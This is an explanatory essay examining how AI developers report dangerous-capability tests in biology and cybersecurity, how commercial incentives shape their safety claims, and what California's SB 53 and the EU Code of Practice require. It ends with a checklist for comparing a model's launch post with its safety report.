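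Google's rules for Gemini 3 Pro set a standard similar to Righetti's. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it has to act as though the model might have. Google describes the information in its multiple-choice tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping an attacker, so it would be reassuring if a model clearly failed those tests.

Gemini 3 Pro almost certainly didn't clearly fail the written biology tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the older Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts on six such tests. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. But Gemini 3 Pro scored as well as or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on written biology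 tests, so these tests can't support a reassuring conclusion.

Google's open-ended questions and expert exercises fit Righetti's method better. Writing usable instructions is only part of an attack, so a model that can't write them probably can't help an unskilled attacker much. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro's answers consistently lacked the necessary detail, which amounts to failing at that task.

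The model didn't fail entirely, since it did save people time. Outside testers also rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels, although they judged that its answers weren't complete or actionable enough to provide significant uplift. Google published no scores or sample answers from these exercises and didn't name the testers. Its evidence addressed the right question better than OpenAI's evidence for o1-preview did, but outsiders can check less of it.

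### What do the reports leave out?

In another critique from 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that in most safety reports, companies published results that often looked strong, then concluded that the model wasn't too dangerous without explaining why. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of dangerous ability but didn't explain what results would have shown that they had reached it.

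He found the same problem in cybersecurity. Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, solved 70% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. OpenAI said its models didn't score high enough on such puzzles to be dangerous, but didn't say what score would have been.

He also described a case in which other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still didn't think Meta's model had dangerous hacking abilities, so in his view Meta had reached the right conclusion from tests that didn't support it. It is therefore much easier to show that a company's evidence is bad than that its model is dangerous.

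Ho and Berg's assessment for Epoch AI was more moderate. They agreed that outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word for what the tests measured. About 80% of Google DeepMind's biology tests were written questions that a computer could mark, as were about half of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. The companies published few details about most of their other biology tests. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy was necessary to avoid helping attackers, but doubted that it explained every omission. Publishing the highest possible score on a test, for instance, is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

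But they didn't conclude that the companies were hiding dangerous models. They thought the tests made it plausible that a model could help an amateur but didn't show it, partly because the tests barely covered practical skill or access to a laboratory. They also expected laboratory trials to leave doubts, because supplying the equipment may overstate the danger and running a trial for only a few weeks may understate it.

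That prediction has held up well, since the laboratory trial published in 2026 made a very large uplift unlikely without ruling out a smaller one. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio also regards the link between test scores and real-world risk as an open question. Stein-Perlman was right that companies often hadn't justified their reassurances, but Ho and Berg's view is the better guide to the danger. Weak evidence for a reassurance should make us less sure that a model is safe, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

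Some omissions would be easy to fix. *STREAM* (2025), developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, sets a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues used it to assess the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly met the requirement, so the companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

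None of the reports met the other seven. Three of the gaps make it especially hard to judge a reassuring verdict:

- None gave an example question, so readers couldn't tell how closely the test resembled a threat.
- None fully described the elicitation, so readers couldn't tell whether a better set-up would have raised the score.
- None stated concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

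The last omission is the most serious, because a company that hasn't said which results would worry it can interpret almost any score as reassuring. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but didn't say how it would combine the results to reach a decision.

Even a small omission, such as leaving out the harder version of a test, can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the virology test, using an easier version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio tested both models on its harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

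Reed and colleagues' comparison covers only three reports, all from spring 2025, by companies that were already among the most open. Righetti helped write both the standard and the comparison, so the comparison doesn't independently confirm his earlier criticism. The team did send its findings to the companies for comment, and its overall impression was that reports had become more detailed over time.

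More detailed reports of dangerous abilities also won't help much if the verdict depends on safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said outside testers had confirmed that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity method of getting dangerous hacking help. But AISI hadn't been able to test the final version properly, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

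### Who benefits from each claim?

A developer benefits if customers believe its model is highly capable and regulators believe it is harmless, so it has an incentive to test for danger less rigorously and to interpret the results as reassuring.

The timing of some releases fits this suspicion. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model, without a safety report. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. xAI's model card for Grok 4 was also late. A company that needs customers now has to advertise right away, but may be able to publish its safety report later.

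Other cases fit the commercial explanation less well, because a company that cared only about seeming harmless would have avoided them. xAI called Grok 4's biology results superhuman in its model card, OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in biology as a precaution, and Anthropic added biology filters that made its newest public model less useful to paying scientists.

Conversely, warnings about danger might themselves be marketing. If a company says its model is almost too dangerous to release, customers may conclude that it is very good. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, introduced Claude Mythos as "Anthropic's most dangerous model", a description that a company selling security tools might welcome. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's hacking scores while rating the model Critical for cybersecurity.

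Publicity alone doesn't explain the restrictions well, though, because blocking paying customers from using a model for biology research costs a company more than issuing a warning. Outside tests also supported the warnings about hacking, since both Mythos Preview and Astra completed AISI's simulated attacks. Those warnings were probably both good publicity and true. The suspicion that warnings are just publicity is harder to dismiss in biology, where no outside test has shown that a 2026 model can enable a novice to complete the laboratory work.

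We can't tell from a company's motives which of its statements, if any, is false. A car dealer has a reason to tell the buyer that a car is fast and the insurer that it is safe. Both claims may be true, and if one is false, the dealer's motives don't show which one.

A company's motives can make its statements less informative. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model is safe, and that the company would call a safe model safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 90% of the time. If the company calls the model safe, we should raise our estimate only to about 51%. The statement is very weak evidence of safety, but it gives us no reason to lower our estimate.

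Statements that go against a company's interests are more informative, because the company is less likely to make them if they are false. OpenAI's report that GPT-5 scored below PhD scientists on laboratory protocols is therefore better evidence about the model than Altman's launch speech. Admissions of weakness in a launch post or of danger in a safety report are more informative for the same reason, unless they also help to advertise the model.

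### What does the law require?

A company probably takes less legal risk by exaggerating its model's expertise than by lying about the model's dangers. US advertising law generally tolerates *puffery*, vague boasts that no reasonable customer would take as fact, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world. But advertisers need evidence for claims that someone could check.

OpenAI's original claim that o1 beat people with PhDs on a benchmark is easy to check. "A legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" is much vaguer and may be harder to challenge, since no exam covers everything and people with PhDs vary a great deal. A company could plausibly defend the phrase as puffery, but the defence might fail because "PhD-level" sounds like a factual comparison and "legitimate" makes customers more likely to take it literally.

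California regulates statements about danger more directly. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, prohibits developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by providing "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

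The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the baseline in an uplift trial.

A claim that a model has PhD-level ability in biology isn't directly about catastrophic risk, so the ban probably doesn't cover it. The ban does cover a false claim that the model couldn't help anyone make a weapon. It would also cover a false warning that the model could, if the falsehood was material, so a company can't safely invent dangers for publicity. California's Attorney General could cite a boastful launch post as evidence that a company didn't believe its own reassurances, but the company could reply that a model with scientific expertise can't necessarily help someone make a weapon.

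The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish certain information by the time they release a new model:

- a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow their safety policy

A large developer could therefore no longer lawfully launch a covered model and publish its safety report later. It must also publish and justify any material change to its safety policy within 30 days. That would only partly solve the problem with Google's September 2025 revision, because Google gave a general reason for it and the law doesn't require companies to judge the same model under both the old and new policies.

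The ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because the science is so uncertain, many mistaken verdicts would probably qualify. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Anthropic supported the bill, which is some evidence that AI companies don't always try to avoid scrutiny.

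Dropping the audits matters most, because someone has to discover that a statement is false before the Attorney General can act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

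SB 53 also holds large developers to their own safety policies, which works only if the policies are specific. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to show that a company has violated its policy. A company may thus lower its legal risk by writing a vaguer policy, without making its models safer.

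A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk encourages companies to avoid the subject. This is a fair concern about interviews and blog posts, but it is less of a problem for safety reports, since large developers have to summarize their risk assessments.

The European Union relies more on reporting to a regulator. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a way to meet them. The experts who led the drafting call the code voluntary in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Stelling and colleagues report that companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets specified risk-management criteria. SB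 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies but doesn't set comparable standards for the content.

### How to compare a launch post with its safety report

A reader can check for most of the common problems with a few questions. The first draws on *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests more clearly, and several others on STREAM.

1. Did the company test the version it released? Did it use the same tools and reasoning effort for the danger tests as for the advertised scores?
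2. Which exam is behind "PhD-level", in which subjects, and who were the people with PhDs?
3. How did human experts do on the danger tests, and did they take the same version?
4. Would a model have to pass this test to be dangerous? If so, did this one clearly fail?
5. Did the company say in advance what result would have changed its verdict?
6. Whose help does the verdict cover: novices, trained scientists or state programmes? Has the definition changed since the last model?
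7. Is the company claiming that the model lacks the ability, or that safeguards block it? If it relies on safeguards, did anyone outside the company test the final version?
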